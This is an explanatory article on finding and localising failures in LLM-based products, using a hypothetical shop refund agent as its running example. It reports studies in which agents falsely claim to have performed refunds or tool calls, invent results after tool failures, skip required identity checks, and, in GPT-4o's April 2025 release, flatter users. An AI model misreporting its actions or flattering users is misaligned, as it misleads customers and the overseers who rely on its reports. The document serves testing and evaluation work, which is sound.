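# Finding and locating undesired behaviours in software built on large language models

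## What an LLM product consists of and how it fails

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Companies build products on these models, such as support chats, coding assistants, telephone agents, and search over a firm's documents. Each product combines a model with a lot of ordinary software. When ordinary software breaks, it often crashes or prints an error. An LLM product can fail without any error appearing in the server logs, for example when a chatbot tells a customer that her money is on its way but nobody has sent it.

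An undesired behaviour is something a product does that breaks a stated requirement or that its owners would forbid if they saw it. Engineers look for these behaviours before and after release, measure how often they occur, and try to trace each one to a cause they can fix.

A hypothetical online shop runs a support agent. An agent is an LLM product that can act by calling other programs. This one may refund up to €100 on its own, needs a human's approval for larger refunds, and must never report a refund it did not make. Real agents regularly break requirements equivalent to the last one, even though it sounds too obvious to write down.

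### One request from start to finish

A customer writes to a shop's AI agent that her kettle arrived broken and she wants her €80 back. Her message goes first to the harness, the code around the model that assembles its context, runs its tools and manages its memory. The context is one long text. It includes the system prompt, where the shop's engineers have set out the agent's role and the refund rules, and descriptions of the tools the model can call to look up an order, issue a refund or ask a human for approval. It may also include passages from the shop's returns policy that a search program selected because they resemble the customer's message. The message itself comes last.

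The harness sends this text to an inference server, a machine that holds the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and runs the model. The server cuts the text into tokens, or word fragments, and the model generates new tokens one at a time. These tokens form either a message for the customer or a tool call, a structured request such as "look up order 5512". The model cannot look anything up itself, so the harness reads the request, runs the program, appends the result to the text and sends everything back to the server. For the kettle, the first tool call returns the price and delivery date, and the second returns a payment number. The model then writes its message and the loop ends.

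*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's server decides the order of the first items in the prompt and supplies the content of one of them, so the people who build a product may not know the exact text that reached the model. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, a step called compaction, and everything after that depends on what the substitute kept.

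### One failure, six possible faults

If a customer reads "I have refunded €80 to your card" but no money has moved, the cause could be in any part of the product.

| Part | Fault | What happens in the run |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | It demands a friendly confirmation at the end of every case and has no instruction for a failed refund | The refund call returns an error and the model confirms anyway |
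| Retrieved documents | The search returns an old policy page, under which the shop refunded broken goods automatically | The model makes no refund call and announces the automatic refund |
| Model | Training has left it with a tendency to report actions it has not taken | Prompt and documents are correct, and the model still makes no call |
| Tool | The refund program returns a success status for a request it has rejected | The model makes a correct call and passes on a false result |
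| Harness | The code that reads the model's output does not recognise the refund call | The call disappears and the customer receives only the text beside it |
| Inference server | It runs a lower-precision copy of the model | The copy produces a malformed call that the original would have got right |

When an LLM product claims to have done something it did not do, the model is the obvious first place to look for the fault. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a bug report in which Codex described in detail how it had started a development server, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected network traffic. The harness had no record of any such call, and the user had never granted access to the tools. *Empty Commitments* (2026) measured how often four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download)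 made such claims when set up as assistants without tools. In 8.7% of replies, they claimed an action that never happened, such as setting a reminder. However, the prompts did not mention that tools were missing, so the prompts could equally be at fault.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that after a tool failed, agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding it, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply signalled the failure. One extra sentence in the prompt, naming a failure state, cut the dishonest answers by an order of magnitude. Much of the apparent lying therefore resulted from tool replies that did not signal the failure and prompts that did not tell the model how to handle it.

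Some tools in commercial use fail without reporting an error. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested production APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another) and found one that accepts "fellowship" as a job type but returns zero rows, with a success status, for "internship". An agent that receives the empty list cannot distinguish a rejected search term from a real lack of internships. Retrieval has a similar weakness because a search tool cannot detect its own failure, as *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out. The tool in that paper's experiments returned a full list of passages even after the experimenters had deleted the relevant documents.

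*PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests chat assistants on simulated users, reports a case similar to the refund agent. When a customer asked about a refund, the model Muse Glimmer 30B announced a look-up or validation in seven replies in a row without ever running a tool. It ran no tools in 45.5% of its 1,452 customer-service conversations, while Qwen 3.8 27B had no such conversations. The model may be at fault, but *PersonaChatBench* notes that the benchmark's own parser might instead have discarded calls that the model emitted on a separate channel. The transcript would be the same in both cases.

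The inference server also affects a model's output, but it is easy to overlook because the model's name stays the same whatever runs it. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared inference engines, the programs that execute a model's weights. One small model scored 78.47% on the reference engine and 61.87% on another, Ollama. The study attributes several of its largest gaps to hidden changes in the prompt or in how the engine picks tokens. For instance, Ollama inserted an extra marker at the start of the text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a smaller change, swapping only the code for one core operation inside a single engine, and the generated text changed on 39 to 55% of prompts. Many of those changes may be harmless rewordings, but one wrong character can make a tool call fail.

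Failures often come from the interaction between two parts of the product. Chen and colleagues collected 255 bugs that appear only when the model produces a particular response and the harness handles it badly. The same model behaviour can look quite different to users of different products. When a model filled in a tool's arguments in an unexpected way, the framework LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 cases, Google's Gemini-CLI most often got stuck retrying (13 of 29), and CrewAI, another framework, mostly showed the user a raw error message (5 of 7). A tester therefore cannot identify the fault from the symptom, which was also a difficulty with the Claude Code faults of 2026.

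*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) classified 385 faults from 40 open-source agent repositories. Infrastructure, such as software dependencies and error handling, had the most faults (155), followed by reasoning and control (86), context and memory (67), and tools (62). Even among the reasoning and control faults, more than half concerned the connection to the model's provider, such as a wrong model name or address. The sample consists of closed bug reports and merged code changes, so it probably undercounts faults that programmers couldn't fix in code.

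### Failure, fault and the other basic terms

A *failure* is the observed wrong behaviour, and a *fault* is the defect that causes it. The table above has one failure and six faults. A fault can be in a product for months before an input triggers a failure, such as a refund request for an order number with a hyphen in it.

A *property* is a requirement specific enough to check against a run of the product. For example, "Whenever the final message reports a refund, the payment record holds a refund for the same order and the same amount" is a property, but "Be honest about refunds" is too vague. The *oracle* is whatever decides whether a run is acceptable. It may be a few lines of code that compare the message with the payment record, a human reviewer, or a second language model.

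The *trace* is the ordered record of one run: messages, reasoning where it is visible, tool calls, tool results and output. Testers need it alongside the final state of the database. If the agent refunds €140 and asks for approval afterwards, the database may look correct, and only the trace shows that the steps happened in the wrong order. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents on simulated phone calls, compares what an agent told the caller with what its tools recorded. A conservative review of 1,290 failed checks found at least 27 open contradictions between the two. One agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but the trace contained a single order and no cancellation.

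*Detection* means establishing that a failure occurs. *Localisation* means tracing it to a step, a component or the model itself, and *repair* means changing the product so that the failure stops. Teams can detect a failure and still struggle to localise it. Of the 255 bugs in Chen and colleagues' study, developers merged a change to the harness for 62 and attributed 39 to the model. For 116, they joined the discussion but did not commit to where the fix belonged.

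### What a tester can see

Many testers have access only to a model's outputs. They send text to a provider's API and receive text back, which is the usual arrangement in industry. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 deployments through interviews, and in 17 of them the team used a closed model, meaning one whose weights the provider does not release. The shop's engineers can still record every tool call in their own harness, but they may not be able to read all of the model's reasoning. Codex, for example, receives the reasoning from OpenAI's server as a summary plus an encrypted block.

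Outside testers also cannot be sure what they are testing. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing models, reports that the site's team could not verify whether a closed API's answer came from the model alone or also from routing, extra processing or tools. Third-party providers that host open-weight models may compress or modify them and sell them under the same name, which is the starting point of *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026).

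Some APIs also return token probabilities. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the text before it: p(reply) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) × … If the refund call has just failed and the model gives 4% probability to the token that would begin a false confirmation, about one run in 25 will begin that way under plain sampling from that exact context. A tester can learn this from a single request, but would need many to estimate it from outputs alone.

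A tester who has the model's weights has the fullest access. They can run the model on a known inference engine with known settings, examine or alter its internal computation, and train it further. For a closed model, only the provider can do this.

### Why ordinary tests miss these failures

A conventional software test fixes an input, runs the program and compares the output with the expected one. That works when the same input always gives the same output. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, by Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, notes that LLM products give varying outputs, sometimes even at settings meant to remove the randomness. If the refund agent makes a false claim in one run out of 50, a test that runs once will pass 98% of the time, and 20 runs will still miss the fault about two times in three. Dobslaw and colleagues therefore distinguish an atomic oracle,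 which judges a single run, from an aggregated one, which judges a set of runs. They examined six open-source testing tools and found none with an explicit mechanism for repeated runs of the same input.

The expected output is also hard to specify, because correct replies can be worded differently. After a successful refund, "Your €80 refund is on its way" and "I've sent the refund, sorry about the kettle" are both fine, but a test for an exact match would reject at least one of them. A test that only searches for the word "refund" would accept both, but it would also accept them if no refund had been made.

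Sometimes two behaviours are both acceptable as conversation, but the product's owners want only one of them. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the invented example of a home assistant that turns on the lights when a user says it is too dark to read. After the provider updates the model without notice, the assistant instead asks whether the user would like a lamp on. The developer's tests check for fixed strings, so they cannot detect the change.

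Failures can also go unnoticed. Of the 255 bugs in Chen and colleagues' collection, 108 were silent errors, the largest group, ahead of 71 crashes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 runs of customer-service tasks. Among failed runs, 44–52% ended with a false claim of completion when only the agent could act on the system, compared with 3% when a simulated user could check the state independently. The settings covered different tasks, so the check may not explain the whole gap. The shop's customer cannot make such a check because she cannot see the payment record, so she will not learn that a claim was false until her bank statement arrives.

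### How teams test now

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects as they stood in May 2026. It found conventional tests in 87.3% of them, tests aimed at security or safety in 60.5%, and some form of evaluation, benchmark or red-teaming (in which testers play the attacker) in 49.7%. Only eight projects (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks, where hostile text in a web page or file steers the agent away from its user's wishes. These figures show only whether tests exist, not whether they would catch anything.

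*Tangent* (Rangeet Pan, Stennett and colleagues, 2026), an empirical study of open-source agent applications, found that only about 7–8% of individual tests target non-functional requirements such as security, performance, resilience and privacy. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports the figure and adds that most of those tests concern security. The 7–8% is compatible with the 60.5%, which counts projects, since a project with a thousand tests needs only one on security to be included. The low figure is worrying for the refund agent because its approval limit is a matter of policy compliance, which Huo and colleagues also class as non-functional.

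Hasan and colleagues studied tests in 39 agent frameworks and 439 agent applications, and found that over 70% of the testing effort went to deterministic parts such as tools and workflows. Under 5% went to the part in which the model plans and decides, and prompts appeared in about 1% of tests. This is understandable, because conventional tests work well on deterministic code. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes a way to extend them somewhat by recording traces, replacing the model with fixed responses and checking the run automatically. The shop could use this method to confirm that its harness blocks an unapproved €140 refund, but not to learn how often the real model would attempt one.

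Companies with agents in service most often rely on people to check them. Of the 31 teams that answered in the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% used human checking, 52% used a language model as judge and 42% used rules; teams could name more than one method. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark set (a curated collection of tasks with expected outputs). They used live comparisons between versions, user feedback and production monitoring, so they learned of some failures from customers who had encountered them.

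## Turning requirements into properties that can be tested

The shop's rule that refunds over €100 need a human's approval doesn't specify whether the limit applies to a payment, an order or a customer. Suppose the agent refunds a €140 order in two payments of €70. Each payment is under the limit, but the total for the order is over it. Somebody has to decide what the limit applies to before a programmer can write a check that tests traces against the rule.

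Teams find out what to check by working through the documents that state the requirements, and by reading traces of the product and noting what went wrong.

### Working from the requirement document

The requirements may come from a returns policy, a contract or the system prompt itself. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that rewrites such a text as a numbered list of atomic requirements and translates them into rules in Datalog, a logic programming language. The pipeline then checks that every relevant requirement has a rule (coverage) and that every rule has a requirement that justifies it (faithfulness). To test faithfulness, a translator that has not seen the original puts each rule back into ordinary language, and the pipeline compares the result with the source. If "over €100" has become "over €1,000", the comparison should reveal the error.

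Many sentences in a policy are not rules. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) uses a language model to classify each sentence as a fact, a behaviour rule, a workflow rule or an example. "Refunds take five working days" is a fact, but the agent can misstate it to a customer, so it may be worth writing a property for it too.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's system prompt and tool descriptions, then checks traces against them. For one airline agent, it produced 68 rules about replies and 36 about the sequence of steps. The researchers checked ten extracted rules by hand and found that nine were faithful to the prompt and one had lost a condition. Losing a condition can turn "never refund without approval" into "never refund". They also checked ten passages of the prompt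 and found nine of them in the rules. These samples are small, but the larger limitation is that AgentPex extracts only requirements that someone wrote down.

### Working from traces

Error analysis finds requirements that nobody wrote down. Husain and Shankar (2025) describe the procedure in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*. Someone who knows the business collects representative traces, or generates some if the product has no users yet. They read each trace and write a free-text note on the first thing that went wrong, because early mistakes tend to cause later ones. If the refund agent looks up order 5521 instead of 5512, it will also quote the wrong price and refund the wrong amount, and noting all three errors would count one mistake three times. They then group the notes into failure types and count each type. They stop when new traces no longer add a type or change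 an existing one, which qualitative researchers call theoretical saturation.

After reviewing 100 traces, the shop might have 14 notes about an outdated returns policy, six about refunds confirmed after an error, and three about approval requests that came after the payment. Each of these problems can become a testable property.

In *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (2026), Husain and Shankar recommend about 100 traces in all, with at least the first 30 annotated by hand before a model suggests anything, because its early guesses can bias the annotator. After that, a model can search the rest for similar failures and propose groupings, and a person accepts or rejects each suggestion. hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives an example of what can go wrong if the model does everything. Users keep complaining about "lag", the model files the complaints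 under "performance issues", and nobody notices that slow replies are a recurring problem.

Whether 100 traces are enough depends on how rare the failures are. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) coded 150 cases from coding tools and needed no categories beyond those in its refined pilot list. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified 3,211 failed debates between LLM agents. Fifty traces were enough to find all their broad failure types and 80.8% of the fine-grained ones, while 2,000 traces revealed 99.2% of the fine-grained ones. A sample of traces can miss rare failures just as repeated tests can. If a failure type occurs in a share p of runs, the probability that n randomly chosen traces contain no example of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a type that occurs in one run in 100, a sample of 100 traces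 has a 37% chance of missing it. Saturation therefore means that the person reading the traces has probably seen the common failures. To find rare and serious ones, a team needs to use the requirement document or search for them deliberately.

If a model picked the traces for their variety or their resemblance to known failures, a team can use the counts to set priorities but not to estimate prevalence.

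### MAST, a ready-made list of failure types

A team could save some reading by starting from an existing list of failure modes. The best-known is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), which covers systems where several LLM agents work together, for example one that plans, one that writes code and one that checks it. Six expert annotators studied seven popular frameworks on more than 200 tasks, comparing their labels and revising the definitions over several rounds. They arrived at 14 failure modes in three categories: specification and system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the result. A language model acting as judge then extended the labelling. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) reports that the collection contains more than 1,600 traces.

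The annotators agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for chance agreement: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If two people would agree on half the labels by chance but agree on 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.88. A value this high means that trained people can apply the definitions consistently, but the list could still be incomplete.

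Specification and system design was the largest category. The most common mode was step repetition, in which an agent redoes something it has already done. That doesn't mean teams should test for repeated steps first, because a mode that is common in failed runs may be common in successful ones too. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both kinds of run, and with the model Gemini-3-Flash, step repetition appeared in more than half of each group. Incorrect verification distinguished the groups much better, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

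Pitre and colleagues found the same pattern in debates. Annotators who did not know the outcome found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 successful runs. Reasoning errors were equally common in successes and failures (35%), but a wrong framing of the question persisted in 8% of successes and 60% of failures. A team that annotates only its failed traces cannot see such differences and may write properties for harmless behaviours.

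MAST also reflects the systems it came from, in which agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied teams whose agents each keep a private context. Three MAST modes, including step repetition, have no counterpart in these teams, and some new failures appear, such as the team never discovering a capability.

For some tasks no list exists. Shbita, Gentile and colleagues (2026) had this problem with Mermaid, a text notation for diagrams, in *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging*. They defined error categories based on what models got wrong, such as malformed syntax and missing activation marks. They then built a benchmark that scores six criteria: syntax, absence of any text besides the diagram, logic, completeness, activation handling, and tracking of errors and status.

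### The main forms of property

A failure type such as "asks for approval too late" still has to be restated as a property that can be tested. Most of these properties take one of five forms.

| Form | Example for the refund agent | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the final state | If an order qualifies for a refund and the customer asked for one, the payment record ends with exactly one refund of the correct amount | The payment record |
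| Forbidden action | The agent never refunds an order that belongs to another customer | Tool calls and customer data |
| Required order of steps | A human approves a refund over €100 before the agent issues it | The ordered trace |
| Limit on frequency | The agent passes at most 5% of refunds under €100 to a human | Many traces |
| Quality of the text | The message explains a refusal clearly and does not blame the customer | A human reader or a judge |

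Checking only the final state takes little effort but misses many violations. Of the 58 customer-service runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had a perfect outcome score, Sharma and colleagues found that 48 broke at least one procedural rule. Most violations across all of Claude's traces (449 of 723) were cases where the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which rarely hurts anyone. However, o4-mini skipped a required identity check seven times, which could let a stranger into someone's account.

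For rules about order, researchers mostly use temporal logic, as *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports in its survey of the field. Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic: G means "at every point in the run", F means "at some later point", and W means "weak until". The approval rule becomes

¬refund(x) W approval(x)

where x is an order worth more than €100. The agent may not refund x until a human has approved x, and if no approval comes, it may not refund x at all. The x has to be the same order on both sides, or an approval for a kettle would also cover a television.

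An agent can satisfy this rule by asking for approval and then stopping. *MENTOR* (2026) deals with the same problem in a booking agent by adding an obligation to finish the task. For the shop, that obligation would be G(approval(x) → F refund(x)), meaning that every approval is eventually followed by a refund. Rules that forbid actions have the same weakness, since an agent that refuses every customer never breaks them.

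Catching the two €70 refunds requires a property of the whole trace. *Agents as Software* (2026) separates conditions on a single action from conditions on what has accumulated over a run, such as a budget. The shop could require that refunds for one order never add up to more than €100 without approval.

Programmers also have to define which event counts as the behaviour being tested. In its customer-service cases, *PersonaChatBench* treats an executed tool call as the decision, so approval in words alone does not count. Under that definition, an agent that only promises a refund has not refunded anything, and the shop needs a separate property to test for such promises.

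A limit on frequency needs an aggregated oracle, because no single run can break it. It suits behaviour that is acceptable now and then.

Code can check part of the text's quality. Elkoussy and Perez require every identifier, file path and number in an agent's answer to appear in some tool output. The same check would catch an invented payment number, but it would pass "your refund is on its way" because that sentence contains no identifier, file path or number. Clarity and tone need a human or a judge, and teams have to validate a judge against human labels before relying on it.

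### Criteria drift

People often don't know exactly what they require until they have graded some outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine industry practitioners using EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, has the user mark outputs as good or bad, and selects the code checks or judge prompts that best match those marks. The researchers supplied the task, which was to extract the names of entities from 100 tweets.

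The participants changed their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Some added a criterion when they met a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants at first failed any output that contained an entity other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another pair shared a criterion against hashtags but interpreted it differently. For "#Nike", one wanted the output to leave Nike out and the other wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code check, which matched only one participant's grades.

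Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people have judged outputs. Their study had nine participants working mostly on a task that was not their own, so it cannot show how much criteria would change in a shop that has handled refunds for years. But later work has found similar revisions elsewhere. The field study *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) reports that experts made their criteria more descriptive during review, and found disagreements with a judge once they compared its scores with the chatbot's outputs. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026) reports that analysing a model's errors led the researchers to tighten their own coding rules and correct some of the human labels they had treated as the standard.

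Drift may not always improve the criteria. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) collected criteria from experts and lay users before and after they saw outputs. Some themes shrank in the second round, possibly because the outputs had narrowed people's attention. One question raised in the study is how much of this is genuine drift and how much is people fitting their criteria to the outputs in front of them. The proper-noun case could be either. A shop should worry about the second possibility, because a reviewer who has seen 50 false refund confirmations and starts to accept the vaguer ones has moved the requirement towards what the model happens to do.

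Newer tools try to accommodate drift in the criteria. Attune, the system in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), derives scoring criteria from the material under evaluation instead of asking for them in advance. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during training as comparisons between responses expose new errors. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a documentation template for judges, has entries for the stopping criterion and for any change to the criteria after tuning. With such a record, a team can tell which grades predate a change and redo them. Otherwise, a change in the pass rate may come from the new criteria rather than from a new version of the product.

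### OpenAI's sycophancy release of April 2025

Sycophancy is a tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

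OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, as did an A/B test that measured ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had not turned that requirement into a property that its deployment evaluations tested. It weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and launched the update.

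The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting this failure because it counted user approval as evidence that the update was good, and people often like being agreed with. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had limited sycophancy.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. It has since promised to include sycophancy evaluations in its deployment process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when the only evidence is qualitative.

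This is OpenAI's own account, and a sycophancy test might also have missed the behaviour. But the testers' unease was a good starting point for error analysis. OpenAI could have collected the conversations that made them uneasy, noted what was wrong in each, and looked for a pattern before deciding whether to launch.

### Many narrow properties or a few broad ones

The shop could check a hundred narrow properties such as "every refund over €100 has a prior approval", or it could ask a judge about a broad one, such as whether the agent "treated the customer honestly and followed policy". Two people will usually agree on whether a narrow property holds, and engineers know where to look when it fails. However, narrow properties catch only the problems somebody thought of. A broad property might catch something like the GPT-4o update, but graders will interpret it differently, and engineers can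 learn little from a single failing score.

Labelling effort also matters. Husain and Shankar estimate that a simple code check may need only a few passing and failing examples, while a judge needs 100 to 200 labelled examples for each failure type. Twenty narrow properties that all need a judge would therefore take 2,000 to 4,000 labels.

Large sets of narrow properties cause trouble of their own. Sharma and colleagues expect alert fatigue if a tool reports every stylistic slip beside serious security failures. Their extracted rules also overlap, so one mistake can count against an agent several times. Combining the results into one score can hide the failures that matter. Elkoussy and Perez calculate compliance as

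C = 1 − (weight of violated properties) / (weight of all properties)

Suppose the shop gives weight 5 to approval, 5 to truthful reporting and 1 to tone. A run that skips approval scores 1 − 5/11 = 0.55. If the shop then adds 30 style rules with weight 1 each, and the run satisfies them all, its score rises to 1 − 5/41 = 0.88 despite the same violation. AgentPex limits this effect by capping the total at the lowest score among its critical checks.

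For the refund agent, the team can sensibly give each rule about money its own narrow check in code and report those results separately. One or two broad questions for a judge can cover the rest of the conversation. When a broad check keeps failing for the same reason, the team can write a narrow property for that failure.

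## Generating tests that bring the behaviour out

Once a team has written its properties, it needs inputs that put the agent in situations where it might break them. For example, a check for unapproved refunds finds nothing if every test customer asks for less than the €100 limit, even if the agent doesn't understand the limit at all.

Methods for generating test inputs differ in how much they adapt to the target. A template gives every target the same tests. An auditor chooses each message based on what the target has just written, and researchers have trained models to provoke failures in one particular target. Adaptive methods tend to find more failures, but the failure rates they measure are harder to relate to ordinary use.

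### Templates

CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software, uses templates. The tester writes a sentence with gaps, such as "My ITEM arrived PROBLEM, REQUEST", and a list of fillers for each gap. Twenty items, ten problems and fifteen ways of asking for money back give 3,000 messages. The tester also attaches an expectation to each template, which is sometimes the right answer. When the tester doesn't know the right answer, the expectation is that a change, such as a new customer name, should make no difference, or that a change should push the result in a particular direction.

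Templates cost almost nothing to run, and anyone can see what they vary, but they contain only the variations their author thought of. They also don't read like real customer messages. A customer may complain about the courier for two messages, attach a photo, and mention the kettle in passing.

### Metamorphic testing

Testing a program on 3,000 messages would normally require 3,000 correct answers to compare its outputs with. Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, avoids this by comparing the program's outputs with each other. As *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains, the tester changes a source input x in a known way to get a follow-up input x′, runs the program f on both, and checks whether the two outputs stand in the expected relation. If an input relation Rᵢ(x, x′) holds, then an output relation Rₒ(f(x), f(x′)) should hold too. The tester writes the relation once and can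 apply it to any number of input pairs.

For the refund agent, one such relation is that rewording a request must not change the decision. A test of it has five steps:

1. Take a source message: "My kettle arrived broken. Could I have my €80 back?"
2. Have a language model reword it: "hi, the kettle was smashed when it got here, I want my 80 euros back".
3. Run the agent on each message, restoring the order and payment records to the same starting state before each run.
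4. Reduce each run to a decision (refunded, sent for approval, refused or asked a question) and an amount.
5. Report a violation if the decisions or amounts differ.

Without the reset in step 3, the second run would find an order that the agent had already refunded, and would quite properly refuse.

A violation doesn't always mean a fault, and *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it may need further analysis. The rewording may have changed the meaning. "My kettle is broken" doesn't say that the kettle arrived broken, and the shop might treat one that broke after a year differently. Chance can also produce violations. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 2% of valid refunds whatever the wording. Two runs will then disagree about 3.9% of the time (2 × 0.02 × 0.98). Testers can measure this background rate by comparing repeated runs of the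 source message, and should attribute only disagreement above that rate to the rewording.

An agent that refuses every refund satisfies this relation, just as it satisfies rules that only forbid actions. It fails a second relation, under which raising the price from €80 to €140 should turn an automatic refund into a request for approval.

In *LLMORPH*, Cho and Ruberto (2026) tested the method at scale without labelled data, applying 36 relations to three models on four language benchmarks in more than 561,000 test executions. Their tool compares outputs on text tasks. For agents, *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) compares the state of the system at the end of each run, so two runs can use different words and tool calls as long as both leave, for example, the same meeting in the calendar.

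Gupta's agents, running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, completed 96.9% of runs with the original task descriptions and 88.1% with changed ones, a difference of 14 failures in 160 runs. The changes included distracting details and mid-task corrections as well as paraphrases, so rewording alone may account for only part of the drop. The benchmark also had only 20 tasks, and the model is now old.

### Random cases, fuzzing and broken tools

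Property-based testing starts from a property and a generator of random cases. For the refund agent, the generator might draw an order value, a number of items, a delivery date and a history of earlier refunds, then have a model write a matching customer message. The program runs the agent on each case and checks the property. When it finds a violation, it simplifies the case until removing anything else would make the failure disappear. A failure with five items, a voucher and two earlier refunds may shrink to one item and one earlier refund, which suggests that the agent doesn't add up separate refunds on the same order.

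Shrinking a failing case is less reliable with a language model because a simpler case may pass by luck. If the agent fails the simpler case 30% of the time, five runs will all pass with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and the shrinking program will wrongly treat the part it removed as essential to the failure. More runs make this error less likely but cost more. A team can save money by testing the harness on thousands of random cases with fixed model responses and using the real model only for a smaller set.

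Fuzzing sends a program large numbers of odd or malformed inputs to see what breaks. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code and change them further. An agent's tools are a natural place to start, with values such as an order number with a hyphen, a negative amount, or a product note 40,000 characters long. ToolFuzz (2025) instead generates user requests to find ones that make a tool crash or lead the agent to a wrong answer. The model fills in a tool's arguments from the tool's description, so a vague description can cause failures even when the tool's code is correct. ChainFuzzer extends fuzzing to sequences of tools, where a strange value may pass harmlessly through the order look-up and cause a failure only when the model copies it into the refund call.

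Fault injection makes the agent's tools fail while leaving the customer's message unchanged. Gupta's benchmark wraps each tool so that calls have a set probability of returning a timeout, a refusal for making too many requests, a truncated reply or data in an unexpected format. With faults in roughly 15–20% of calls, a simple agent that alternates reasoning and tool calls recovered from 38 of 47 faults. A more elaborate agent that also reflects on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52. The difference is too small to settle which design is better, but it gives some reason to doubt that extra reflection helps an agent recover from tool faults.

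For the shop, the most revealing fault to inject is probably a timeout that arrives after the payment has gone through. An agent that retries will pay the customer twice, and one that gives up will tell her that no payment was made. The agent should check the payment record before retrying or giving up. The shop should also inject failures that return a success status, because agents are far more likely to invent results when the tool's reply doesn't show that something went wrong.

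### Petri: an auditor, a target and a judge

All of these methods require someone to decide in advance what to vary, whereas an auditor decides during the conversation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released an open-source auditor called Petri in October 2025. A tester gives it a seed instruction, which is a short, plain-language description of a situation to explore. For the refund agent, the instruction could be: "Play a customer whose refund call fails. See whether the agent tells you the money is on its way."

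Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes how an audit runs. The auditor plans a scenario, writes a system prompt for the target, declares some tools and sends the first user message. After each reply, it writes the next message or makes up the result of a tool call. No real tool runs, so in the refund scenario the auditor can make any tool call return an error, but there is no payment record to check afterwards.

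The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point, and only the auditor keeps a record of the abandoned branch. In Meridian Labs' example, a user at the start of a manic episode wants to empty their savings and drive to Nevada that night. If the target urges them to talk to someone first, the auditor can go back, leave out the savings, and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. This tests whether the target is still cautious when the request is softer.

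When the conversation ends, a judge model scores the trace from 1 to 10 on a list of dimensions such as sycophancy, citing the messages that support each score. It also rates the audit itself, including whether the auditor ran a valid scenario or got stuck in a loop. Testers should read the audit ratings first, because a target that appears to lie about a refund may have relied on two made-up tool results that contradicted each other.

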